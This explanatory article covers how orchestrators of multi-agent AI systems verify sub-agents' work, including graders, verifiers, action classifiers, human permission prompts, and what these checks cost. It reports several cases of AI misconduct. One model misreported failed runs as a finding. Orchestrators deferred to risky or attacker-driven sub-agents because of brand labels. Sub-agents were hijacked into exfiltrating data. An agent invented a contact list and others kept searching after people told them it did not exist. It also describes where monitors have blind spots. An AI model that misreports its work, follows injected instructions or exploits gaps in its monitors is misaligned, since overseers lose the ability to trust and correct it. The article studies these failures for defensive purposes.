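Some inputs can't be fixed in advance. A sub-agent may find a flight for $420 at 10:10, and the price may be $510 when the orchestrator books it at 10:12. The orchestrator can make the order conditional on the price still being $420 or less, which the airline's system checks at the moment of purchase.

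## How far can another model's judgement be trusted?

Another model can filter out many bad results, but its approval alone shouldn't lead to anything irreversible. Orchestrators use a model to check results that no test or proof can verify. The release notes are one example, because a program can't check whether they describe the changes correctly.

The orchestrator can ask a model to grade the notes, ask a second agent to study the code changes and write its own account for comparison, or ask a model to review what the sub-agent did while writing. A grader with the list of changes will probably notice if the notes leave one out. Finding a change that the notes describe wrongly may require someone to redo the work. Only a review of the sub-agent's actions is likely to reveal that it uploaded unreleased code to an outside website.

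### Grading the result

A grader receives the task, the result and usually some criteria, and returns a verdict. In *Verified Multi-Agent Orchestration* (March 2026), Zhang, Cui and colleagues tested this design on market research questions that have no single right answer, such as what explains a change in customer satisfaction.

A planning model splits each question into sub-questions and writes criteria for answering them. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 do the research. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then grades each answer as complete, partial or incomplete, lists missing points and contradictions, and recommends accepting the answer, trying again or escalating. The system retries the weak answers, keeps the agents' earlier findings, and can add new sub-questions. In one example, two of five answers were complete after the first round. The system retried the other three and added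 two sub-questions, and six of the seven were complete after the second round.

The researchers used 25 questions to compare this system with a single agent that had all the same tools, and with a fixed sequence of agents that had no grader. Opus 4.5 scored the final answers from 1 to 5. Human experts reviewed its scores and changed fewer than 15% of them.

| Measure | Single agent | Fixed sequence | Grading and replanning |
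|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Source quality | 2.6 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Text processed, compared with the single agent | 1 × | 3.5 × | 8.5 × |

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the grader. The full system also divides each question according to its content, replans, and processes more than twice as much text as the fixed sequence, so some of the gain may come from extra research. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the components separately and that the judge and the workers belong to the same model family. The judge and the grader are the same model, so the system had several rounds to pass that model's checks before being scored by it.

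Most of the replanning steps were retries, which the researchers attribute largely to failed tools and searches that found too little. Noticing an incomplete answer is useful but takes less judgement than noticing a wrong one. In more than three-quarters of cases, the work stopped because another round would have brought little improvement or the system had reached a limit on rounds or text. An orchestrator that uses such a grader therefore needs a rule for answers that never pass, such as listing the gaps in the final report.

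The grader also couldn't establish that a claim was correct, only that it was present and had a source. Suppose the release notes tell customers that an invoice dated 31 January is now due on 3 March, which is the old, wrong date. A grader could still mark the notes complete if its criteria required them to mention the date repair and cite the code change.

A grader that reads only a finished report can miss errors in the work behind it. The research group Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, and *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran on other models. Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. The report made a clear claim with data behind it, so finding the mistake required checking the settings or rerunning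 the experiment.

### Repeating the work

In the purest form of independent repetition, a second agent gets the same task without seeing the first agent's answer. Suppose each agent is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent. Both are right in 81% of tasks, both are wrong in 1%, and exactly one is wrong in the remaining 18%. If the orchestrator accepts only matching answers, at most 1.2% of the answers it accepts are wrong. The share is lower if two wrong answers usually differ.

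The drawback is that nearly one task in five needs a third opinion. Repetition also works best when the answer is short, such as a date or a name. Two sets of release notes will never match word for word, so a model has to judge whether they agree. That model can make the same mistakes as any other model used as a grader.

Many systems give a second agent the proposed answer and ask it to check the answer with its own research. *HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes one such system. A planning model divides a question into a tree of smaller tasks. For each task at the end of a branch, a local orchestrator sends out researchers and verifiers. A verifier receives the task, the proposed answer and the researchers' reports. Its instructions are to list every requirement, check the facts independently, redo the calculations and confirm exact values. It then returns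 a verdict of "confirmed", "needs correction" or "incomplete". The local orchestrator is supposed to finish only when a verifier has confirmed the answer or no promising line of research remains.

The verifier runs new searches, but it already has the answer it is checking. It may therefore search for pages that support that answer and miss a better answer.

Deng and colleagues compared their system with two single-agent systems and with Agent Team, in which a main agent runs sub-agents in parallel and combines their reports. All four used the same underlying model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on the two research benchmarks, which use marking schemes.

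| Benchmark | Single agent (ReAct) | Single agent (DeepSeek Harness) | Agent Team | HTN-Orchestrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 73.9 | 80.3 | 87.3 | 89.7 |
| FrontierScience-Research | 25.0 | 31.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 74.0 | 76.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| SUPERChem (chemistry) | 65.2 | 66.8 | 68.8 | 73.4 |
| PRL-Bench (physics research) | 36.1 | 39.9 | 35.8 | 46.0 |

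HTN-Orchestrate did best on every benchmark, but these comparisons don't isolate the verifier either. None of the three reduced versions tested on 200 BrowseComp questions removed only the verifier. The closest one replaced each local orchestrator and all its workers, including the verifiers, with a single researcher agent. Accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.5%, a difference of five questions. The full system correctly answered 12 questions that the reduced version missed, and missed seven that the reduced version got right. If the two were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 36% of the time. The full system also sent out almost four times as many workers per question.

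One case shows how a verifier might help. The task was to name the conductor of a concert, using clues from a 2008 review. The full system searched from several clues at once, found a candidate, sent a verifier to check the chain of evidence, and gave the right name. The reduced version named a different conductor without establishing that the review connected that person to the concert. But the full system's extra searches may have mattered more than the verifier.

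The system used an average of 21 workers on the questions it got right and 47.5 on those it got wrong. An orchestrator could therefore treat an answer that took unusually many workers as doubtful, even if a verifier has confirmed it.

### Reviewing the sub-agent's actions

A model can also examine a sub-agent's actions, regardless of the quality of the result. Claude Code normally asks the user for permission before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative in which a language-model classifier makes most of these decisions.

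The classifier also checks both ends of a delegation. When the orchestrator hands over a task, the classifier assesses whether the user wanted it and can refuse the delegation. This check has to happen at the handover because the orchestrator's instruction replaces the user's request inside the sub-agent, so the task looks fully authorised there.

When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews its whole action history, since something the sub-agent read during the task may have hijacked it. If the classifier finds a problem, the software puts a security warning in front of the result rather than discarding it, so a false alarm doesn't waste good work. The orchestrating model has to decide what to do about the warning, and by then the sub-agent has already acted.

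In the branch repair, this return check might warn the orchestrator that the sub-agent sent a password file to an unknown website. It would be much less useful for catching an honest mistake, because a sub-agent that miscalculates a due date may open the same files, run the same commands and edit the same lines as one that gets it right.

Anthropic has published error rates for the classifier's decisions on individual actions. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a set of 10,000 real tool calls from the company's employees. It missed about nine of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions (17%). With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

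These figures depend on how readily the classifier flags actions. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage rechecks only the flagged actions. The first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous actions. The second stage removed most of the false alarms but also let more dangerous actions through.

None of these rates applies to the return check, which looks at a whole history, or to the correctness of results. If the return check judged each action separately, with a 0.4% chance of a false alarm on each, it would attach a warning to about 55% of harmless jobs with 200 actions. A model that reads the whole history together may do much better. It may detect that two innocent-looking actions are dangerous together, but it may also miss one bad action among hundreds.

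In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the branch's history. A list of permitted changes, like the one in the repair contract, would leave a verifier with less to guess.

### How errors add up

A verifier's effect depends on how many results are bad to begin with, what share of those it catches, and what share of the good results it rejects. Suppose 100 of 1,000 results are bad, and the verifier catches 80% of the bad ones and rejects 5% of the good ones.

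- Of the 100 bad results, it rejects 80 and accepts 20.
- Of the 900 good results, it rejects 45 and accepts 855.

The orchestrator receives 875 accepted results, of which 20, or about 2.3%, are bad. More than a third of the rejected results (45 of 125) are good. In general, if a share b of results is bad, and the verifier catches a share c of the bad ones and rejects a share r of the good ones, the share of accepted results that are bad is

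b(1 − c) / [b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − r)]

Now suppose a job has ten steps and each needs an accepted result. If the steps fail independently, the chance that at least one accepted result is bad is

1 − (1 − 0.0229)¹⁰ ≈ 21%

Without a verifier, the chance that a job contains at least one bad result is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The verifier removes about two-thirds of that risk, but one job in five still contains a bad result. The next table shows how the risk changes with the catch rate when the other two assumptions stay the same.

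| Bad results caught | Bad results among those accepted | At least one in ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.5% | 67% |
| 40% | 6.6% | 49% |
| 80% | 2.3% | 21% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 6% |

A verifier that catches no errors is slightly worse than no verifier, because it still rejects some good results. In the VeriMAP experiment, a generic model check appears to have accepted every wrong answer on the harder programming tasks.

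An organisation can estimate the catch rate by planting known errors and counting how many the verifier finds. About 250 planted errors are enough to measure a rate near 80% to within five percentage points. But planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. Anthropic's classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of the real dangerous actions. However, the two sets contained different kinds of behaviour.

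The ten-step figure also assumes that steps fail independently. If a single misunderstanding spoils either all ten steps or none, the chance of at least one bad result is only 2.3%, but when that happens, all ten results are bad. In other jobs, a bad result at step three becomes an input to step four. The verifier at step four may treat that input as correct and approve work that follows logically from a mistake.

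### Shared blind spots

Suppose a second verifier checks everything the first one accepted and has the same error rates. If its mistakes are independent of the first verifier's, it catches 80% of the remaining bad results. Only 0.5% of accepted results are then bad, and the chance of at least one bad result in ten steps falls from 21% to 5%.

If the second verifier misses nearly the same errors as the first, it may catch only 20% of the bad results that the first one missed. The share of accepted results that are bad then falls only from 2.3% to 1.9%, and the chance of at least one bad result in ten steps falls from 21% to 18%. If the second verifier also rejects another 5% of the good results, the orchestrator loses as much good work as it would with an independent verifier but gets much less protection.

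Repeating the work has the same weakness. If 5% of tasks mislead every available agent in the same way, repetition cannot bring the error rate below 5%.

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways this can happen. In *monoculture collapse*, agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. In *conformity bias*, agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them independently. Conformity can arise even between different models if each reads the others' opinions before giving its own. In Anthropic's experiments with groups of four agents, some agents gave way once the others agreed.

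### Favouring its own work, or a familiar brand

An orchestrator often uses one model both to do the work and to check it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published by Epoch AI in November 2026, reports results from six recent models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. A verifier with this preference would accept bad results that resemble its own output.

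A more capable model may still favour its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability didn't reduce this self-preference and could make it worse.

Preference can also depend on a label. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (September 2026), Mao, Qian and colleagues tested how orchestrators treat sub-agents that appear to come from a particular company's family of models. Each task gave the orchestrator four sub-agents, one with a risky goal, such as following an attacker's instructions, and three that worked in the user's interest. The researchers could change the name, capability level or family that the orchestrator saw for each sub-agent. They collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of orchestrating model and agent software.

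When the family labels were accurate, the orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks. When the researchers reversed the labels, so that outsiders appeared to belong to the orchestrator's own family and vice versa, the figure rose to 74.6%. The share of tasks in which the risky response determined what happened rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. In the paper's worked examples, the set of models changed along with the labels, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

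Even when another sub-agent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator took the risky advice or let the risky sub-agent carry out the work in 72.0% of cases, averaged across the 16 systems. This figure contains some error because a model judged the runs, and its verdicts on a sample of 96 runs agreed well but not perfectly with those of human experts.

### Making a model's judgement more reliable

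Using a different model for the check is the obvious way to reduce shared blind spots, and Mao and colleagues found some support for it. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks after a correction from a sub-agent in the same model family, but in only 3.3% after a correction from another family. They don't explain the difference, and they studied dangerous advice, so the gain may be smaller for ordinary factual errors. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same public text, so they may share misconceptions.

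Hiding who wrote a result removes the label that can bias a verifier. Mao and colleagues tried this with one orchestrating model, MiniMax-M3, in three kinds of agent software. Hiding authorship improved 20 of 24 measures of vulnerability, but harm at the end of the task fell in only one of the three and rose slightly in the other two. Proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine increased final harm in all three, perhaps because it made a misleading cue more credible. An orchestrator can keep each agent's verified identity in its records and show the verifier only "result A" and "result B". A model might still recognise its own style, so hiding authorship may not fully remove self-preference.

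A verifier should also judge the evidence, not the sub-agent's explanation of it. Any result can influence the model that reads it, whether through a confident tone or a deliberate instruction. Anthropic's classifier therefore receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's comments or tool output. When the company added the comments and tool output in a test, the classifier became worse at judging overeager actions. Giving it only the agent's actions produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

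For the release notes, the verifier should get the original request, the code changes and the notes. It doesn't need the sub-agent's message about how carefully it worked. A verifier that checks facts has to read the sources, so it can't avoid outside text altogether. Giving it no permission to change anything and restricting its verdict to a few fixed options can make it safer. For factual claims, it can require a source and an exact quotation. Similarly, when HTN-Orchestrate abandons a plan and starts again, it carries over only findings that have both.

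There is less direct evidence for fresh searches. They can uncover facts that the first agent missed, as they may have done in the conductor case, but Deng and colleagues didn't measure their effect separately. HTN-Orchestrate's smallest lead over Agent Team was on BrowseComp, the only one of the five benchmarks in which agents could search the web. That doesn't show that searching is unhelpful, because Agent Team could also search and already scored 87.3%. The orchestrator could make the second search more independent by withholding the proposed answer until the verifier has found its own.

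Even an accurate verdict has no effect if the orchestrator ignores it. When Mao and colleagues required orchestrators to consult all four sub-agents and one of them recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. Risk also spread less often when the correction came before the first action (13.4% of tasks) than when it came afterwards (56.5%). For a consequential step such as publishing the release, ordinary software should therefore hold the result until the check has passed, so that the orchestrating model can't overlook or dismiss a warning.

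## What do expiry and checking cost in delay and human attention?

Expiry and automatic checks usually add little delay, because programs do the work in milliseconds or minutes. Checks by people take longer, and in one large test people missed most of the danger they had a chance to stop. A single figure for overhead would hide this difference, so four costs need separate treatment:

- *Machine delay* is the time that work waits for a program to finish a check or renew a token.
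- *Computing cost* is the price of extra model calls and test runs, whether or not anything waits for them.
- *Interrupted work* is work that stops or starts again because a token expired or a check rejected a good result.
- *Human attention* is the time people spend reading requests and deciding on them.

### Which checks hold up the branch repair?

A check delays a job only if the next step has to wait for the answer. The checks in the branch repair might look like this, with invented times:

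| Check | Time | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| The host checks the sub-agent's token | A few milliseconds | The push |
| A classifier checks a command that would clear a database | 1 second | The command |
| The 412 original tests run in a clean copy | 3 minutes | The merge |
| A program compares ten years of due dates | 10 seconds | The merge |
| A model reviews the patch | 20 seconds | The merge |
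| The developer approves the release | 40 minutes in a queue, then 2 minutes of reading | Publication |

The token check and the command check each have to finish before the action they guard. The next three checks have to finish before the merge, but they can run at the same time, so they delay the merge by three minutes instead of three and a half. Meanwhile, the orchestrator can draft the release notes, which are easy to change if the patch fails.

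The developer spends two minutes on the release but delays it by 42 minutes. The orchestrator could send the request while the tests are still running, but the developer might then approve a faulty patch. A safer way to shorten the wait is to warn the developer at 10:09 that a request will probably arrive a few minutes later.

Expiry also adds little delay unless a person has to renew the token. Software can do it in a fraction of a second. But if the token expires one minute before the repair is finished, and only the developer can renew it, that last minute of work could wait an hour while the developer is at lunch.

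When several agents work on the same question, the slowest one can hold up the rest. Aegean, a protocol described in *Reaching Agreement Among LLM Agents*, stops the group as soon as enough agents agree. On four sets of math problems, it cut the delay by a factor of 1.2 to 20 and kept answer quality within 2.5%. But early agreement is weak evidence that an answer is correct if the agents share a model and therefore its mistakes.

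### Do more agents justify their computing cost?

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with six ways of organising several agents. All seven setups used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the same scoring and a common set of tools, and each ran three times on 3,302 tasks from ten benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy and average tokens per task. Tokens here are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, and their number determines the price of a model call.

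| Workflow | Correct answers | Tokens per task | Compared with single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 76.7% | 23,713 | 1 × |
| EvoAgent | 79.7% | 30,037 | 1.27 × |
| ChatEval | 74.9% | 103,023 | 4.34 × |
| LLM-Debate | 74.7% | 32,987 | 1.39 × |
| Jarvis | 69.3% | 8,654 | 0.36 × |
| CAMEL | 68.6% | 7,725 | 0.33 × |
| AutoGen | 67.9% | 11,635 | 0.49 × |

Only EvoAgent, which gradually improves its agents' instructions, did better overall than the single agent. The single agent used about 31,000 tokens per correct answer, and EvoAgent used about 207,000 extra tokens for each correct answer it gained over the single agent.

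Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the task. ChatEval, in which agents with different roles discuss the answer, scored 85.3% on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 63.1% for the single agent. On 30 competition mathematics problems, ChatEval scored 4.4% and the single agent scored 48.9%.

Discussion between agents can also make answers worse. In one ChatEval run on school mathematics, Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the group's final answer on 371 tasks. The group changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones and only six wrong answers to correct ones. These tasks were a subset of one run, and the comparison doesn't show at which step the correct answers were lost. Still, an orchestrator that adds a discussion round should keep the original answer and measure how often the discussion makes it worse.

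The ranking also depends on the kind of work and the model. On 165 research tasks that involved searching and reading files, Jarvis scored 46.7% against the single agent's 37.6% and used 28% fewer tokens. With another model, Qwen3-32B, all six multi-agent workflows did worse than the single agent on the same tasks. Both results come from single runs. None of the comparisons measures the cost of checking separately, and GPT-4.1 is now old, so the figures are mainly a reason for organisations to measure accuracy and cost on their own tasks.

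### Why can a late correction make things worse?

A slow check can do harm even if the verifier is always right. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, June 2026, revised September) models this problem mathematically.

The model makes strong simplifying assumptions. Each agent's belief about a claim is a single number. In every round, agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, and neighbours influence each other equally. Some agents always hold the true value. A verifier also has the true value and pulls the other agents towards it, but each correction is based on their error several rounds earlier.

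Itkin separates the group's errors into independent patterns. If messages between agents and corrections from the verifier are both τ rounds late, and nothing else pushes the agents away from the truth, each pattern x follows

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − βxₜ₋τ

The combined strength β is η(μ + κ), where η is the size of each adjustment, μ is the pull between agents for that pattern, and κ is the verifier's pull. The error dies out only if

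0 < β < 2 sin(π/(4τ + 2))

For the whole group to settle, this has to hold for the largest μ. The limit falls quickly as the delay grows:

| Delay in rounds | Upper limit on β |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.15 |

Suppose agents estimate how many hours a release will take, and their estimate has been ten hours too high for several rounds. The delay is two rounds and β is 0.8, so each correction removes 80% of the error from two rounds earlier. The first correction subtracts eight hours, which leaves the estimate two hours too high. But the next two corrections still respond to the ten-hour error, so each subtracts another eight hours, and the estimate ends up 14 hours too low. Later corrections push it up to 21.5 hours too high, and the swings keep growing. With β at 0.3, the estimate falls at most 2.6 hours too low and then settles.

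The agents' influence on one another through old messages adds to the verifier's influence, so the more strongly agents react to those messages, the less strongly the verifier can correct them without causing oscillation. With a delay of two rounds, the agents can oscillate even without a verifier.

The evidence that real agents behave this way is weak. In a simulated network of ten agents, oscillation began at the first tested strength above the predicted limit, which supports the mathematics. In an exploratory experiment with language models, an outside program calculated the corrections, and longer delays made numerical errors vary more in five of six models. Itkin's test with 400 factual questions couldn't establish whether delay made the errors more or less variable, largely because the agents often gave no answer. The September revision also reports that in some earlier experiments,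 runs labelled with delays of zero and one both had no delay.

Software can avoid the simplest form of the problem by attaching to each correction the version number of the work the reviewer read. Suppose a patch produces due dates that are one day late, and two reviewers each ask the sub-agent to move them one day earlier. If the sub-agent applies both requests, the dates will be one day early. With version numbers, it can apply the first request and discard the second as out of date.

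### How carefully do people read permission prompts?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts when Claude Code asks them for permission instead of leaving the decision to its classifier. A careful person would also approve most commands if most were harmless, so the figure alone isn't evidence of carelessness.

A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.

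The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Part of the drop may be because people who click quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

People caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If every prompt had gone to both, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. A tired reviewer therefore adds very little to a good classifier, at least for commands like these.

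The testers worked in an artificial environment, not on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Developers might be more careful with their own code, though perhaps less careful when nobody is evaluating them. The 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands, and the classifier did worse on the real cases that Anthropic published earlier.

Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude Code, built the classifier, and published the experiment to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Claude Code can also run for longer if it interrupts people less.

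Anthropic's data from real use points the same way. Among sessions its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This evidence is less reliable because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and because a model graded the harm.

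Many people also avoid the prompts. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

The classifier still requires some human attention. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

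### Grants that need a person to renew them

These results strengthen the case for letting software handle routine renewals. If the developer had to approve all 95 renewals of the five-minute tokens in the eight-hour database job, 45 would come after the fiftieth prompt. Past that point, testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about one dangerous command in 20. The developer could catch an even smaller share of dangerous renewals, because a renewal request usually looks exactly like the last one.

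People seem to give larger decisions more thought. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes and 3% of its permission prompts. Users probably reject some plans over taste rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that people read them.

The developer could therefore approve the repair plan once, including the branch, the permitted actions and a final deadline of 11:00. Software would renew the short-lived tokens within those limits. The developer would get another request only if the sub-agent needed something new, such as access to a second branch, time beyond 11:00 or permission to publish. Each request should show what has changed since the last approval.

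If the developer doesn't answer, the grant should still end. To limit the interruption, the sub-agent can save its work and request a new grant ten minutes before the deadline. The new grant would begin when the old one ends, so asking early wouldn't give the sub-agent any extra authority.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest making some approvals harder, for example by asking the person to write a justification when a case is unusual or uncertain. They also warn of *alarm fatigue*, in which people stop responding properly because they get too many alerts. Someone who had to write a justification 95 times a day would probably enter the same sentence each time.

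### A rule for when to check

A simple rule illustrates when a check is worth doing. The numbers are invented. Let p be the chance that a result is bad, d the share of bad results the check catches, and f the share of good results it rejects. The check costs c, redoing rejected work costs R, and using a bad result causes a loss L.

Without a check, the expected loss is pL. With one, the orchestrator always pays c. It also pays R for each bad result it catches, L for each one it misses, and R for each good result it rejects. The expected cost is

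c + p[dR + (1 − d)L] + (1 − p)fR

This is less than pL if

p·d·(L − R) > c + (1 − p)·f·R

Suppose p = 0.05, d = 0.8, R = $2, c = $0.50 and f = 0.05. Checking then pays if a bad result would cost more than about $17. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change | Checking pays if the loss exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | $17 |
| Bad results are rarer (p = 0.01) | $77 |
| The check catches fewer bad results (d = 0.4) | $32 |
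| The check rejects more good results (f = 0.25) | $26 |
| A person spends five minutes on it (c = $5) | $129 |

Whether human approval is worth its cost depends heavily on the catch rate. Suppose a prompt costs $1 of someone's time and the other numbers stay the same. At the testers' early catch rate of 17%, the prompt is worthwhile if the potential loss exceeds $131. At their later rate of 5%, the potential loss must exceed $440.

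The loss L can include other agents' wasted time. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share a digital workspace. An agent running OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list over four days, each spending more than eight hours. Opening the file at the start would have taken seconds. The agents kept searching even after people had repeatedly told them that there was no list.

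The rule depends on p and L, which an orchestrator rarely knows precisely. An attacker can raise p by targeting the tasks that nobody checks. The rule also uses averages, so it is unsuitable for a loss that an organisation couldn't survive, and it leaves out losses to outsiders unless someone includes them in L.

### Cheaper ways to check

Filtering results with a cheap check first can reduce how many get a costly one. Suppose 50 of 1,000 results are bad, and a person who reviews a result for $5 catches 80% of the bad ones. Reviewing all 1,000 costs $5,000 and catches 40 bad results. A model that costs $0.05 per result could first flag 80% of the bad results and 10% of the good ones. The person would then review only the 135 flagged results, and the total cost would fall to $725. If the two checks make independent mistakes, they would catch 32 bad results instead of 40.

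In *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, Wang, Xie and colleagues propose a filter for groups of agents that discuss an answer. After each round, the system looks up similar earlier discussions with known outcomes and cautiously estimates the chance that the current answer is right. It acts only if the estimate is above the user's threshold, and can otherwise send the question to a person.

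A filter is unsafe if an attacker can learn what passes it, because nobody looks at the results it accepts. A filter based on past cases is also unreliable when the new case is unlike any of them. In both situations, people should review a random sample of the accepted results as well.

Random sampling works best for estimating how often a sub-agent fails. If the orchestrator checks 10% of the results and catches 80% of the bad ones in that sample, it catches only 8% of all bad results. On average, 11 or 12 bad results get through before it detects the first. That may be acceptable for labels on a thousand photographs, where the orchestrator can go back and check the rest, but it is unsafe for payments, where one bad result can do serious harm. Sampling also fails if the sub-agent can predict which results the orchestrator will check, so the orchestrator should choose them after delivery.

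Limits and checks can instead be stricter for actions that are harder to undo. Tomašev and colleagues would let trusted agents hold standing permissions for routine, reversible work. In sensitive fields such as healthcare, an agent would get access only for the immediate task, and a person might have to approve it. For the branch repair, the orchestrator could require a quick check before a push to the side branch and the developer's approval before publication.

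This approach is unsafe if someone misjudges what is reversible. Git can restore an old version of a file, but a password in that file stays exposed if a stranger has already read it. A push may also start an automatic job that sends emails. And an agent can make so many reversible changes that nobody has time to reverse them, such as small edits to 10,000 customer records that staff are already using.

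With *provisional acceptance*, the orchestrator uses a result immediately and checks it later. Suppose a slow test takes 40 minutes and fails 5% of the time. Waiting for the test always delays the work by 40 minutes. If the orchestrator continues instead, a failure wastes those 40 minutes plus ten more to undo the work, so the expected delay is 2.5 minutes.

Tomašev and colleagues describe a version for markets in which agents hire one another. The sub-agent deposits money before it starts, and the client has a fixed period to challenge the result by depositing a matching sum. If nobody challenges it, the result stands. If the two sides can't settle a challenge automatically, a panel of people or agents decides who gets the money. An error that appears after the challenge period still lowers the sub-agent's reputation.

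Provisional acceptance is unsafe if the result leads to an irreversible action before the check finishes. A deposit may compensate the client for a deleted database, but it won't restore the data. Undoing a result also gets harder as other agents build on it. The grant that allowed a change may have expired by the time the check fails, so the orchestrator needs to keep the authority to reverse the change or be able to get it quickly.

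### The Australian government's August 2026 report

The account of AI Village comes from a report that Gradient Institute, a research organisation, wrote for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Reid and colleagues describe possible controls and leave each organisation to choose among them. They make no policy recommendations, and the report doesn't commit the government to any action.

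They treat human attention as a limited resource. An organisation can cap the number of reviews per person and track how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often reviewers overrule the agents. When there are too many requests, it can slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. If a reviewer can properly consider 12 requests an hour and the agents send 30, the queue grows by 18 requests an hour.

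Automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people decide on those that are irreversible, unusual or likely to have serious effects. Reid and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among the requests people review. An organisation could then see whether its reviewers do better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They would reserve some decisions for people so that reviewers keep their skills.

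The report's controls for sub-agents include shutting them down along with their orchestrator and giving each one a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails. During a long task, the system can save checkpoints and return to the last good one. Reviewers need the power to stop an agent, withdraw its tools and reverse its actions, since approval means little if they can't intervene afterwards.

When no central provider can announce that a credential is invalid, existing systems rely on credentials that expire quickly. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the frequent renewals are a poor fit for long-running agents. Their report draws on published research and interviews with companies, and it doesn't measure how much each control would cost or how well the controls would work together.

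### Should some checks be mandatory?

The argument for a legal or industry-wide minimum is that competition rewards agents that skip checks. An agent that handles a payment without verifying the account number can do it faster and for less than one that verifies it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose *safety floors*, verification steps that are mandatory for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions and handling health data.

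Sellers may check too little when customers bear part of the loss. With the original numbers, the checking rule has a seller that bears the whole loss check any task that could lose more than about $17. If customers bear 90% of the loss, the seller has a reason to check only when the total loss could exceed about $170.

The argument against requiring a minimum level of checking is that someone has to pay for it. A $0.50 check adds almost nothing to the cost of a $20,000 payment but 10% to the cost of sending $5. For the smaller payment, the check would cost more than it saves on average, but the user would have to buy it anyway, and some people might lose access to the service as a result.

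Optional checks can also hurt people with little money. Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety could become a luxury good, with richer users buying well-checked work and everyone else relying on unchecked agents. They want a basic level of reliability for all users and mandatory checks for sensitive tasks, but they don't explain who should pay for this.

Providers can absorb some of the cost of checking. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging Claude Code users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra text that the classifier processes. Absorbing the cost is easier for a cheap automatic check than for review by a doctor or an accountant.

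A minimum requirement for human review seems easier to justify for tasks that could seriously harm someone else than for all delegated work. If the rule only requires a person's approval, a company can comply by having a tired employee click through hundreds of prompts. That would be harder if the rule required reviewers to catch a stated share of planted errors.
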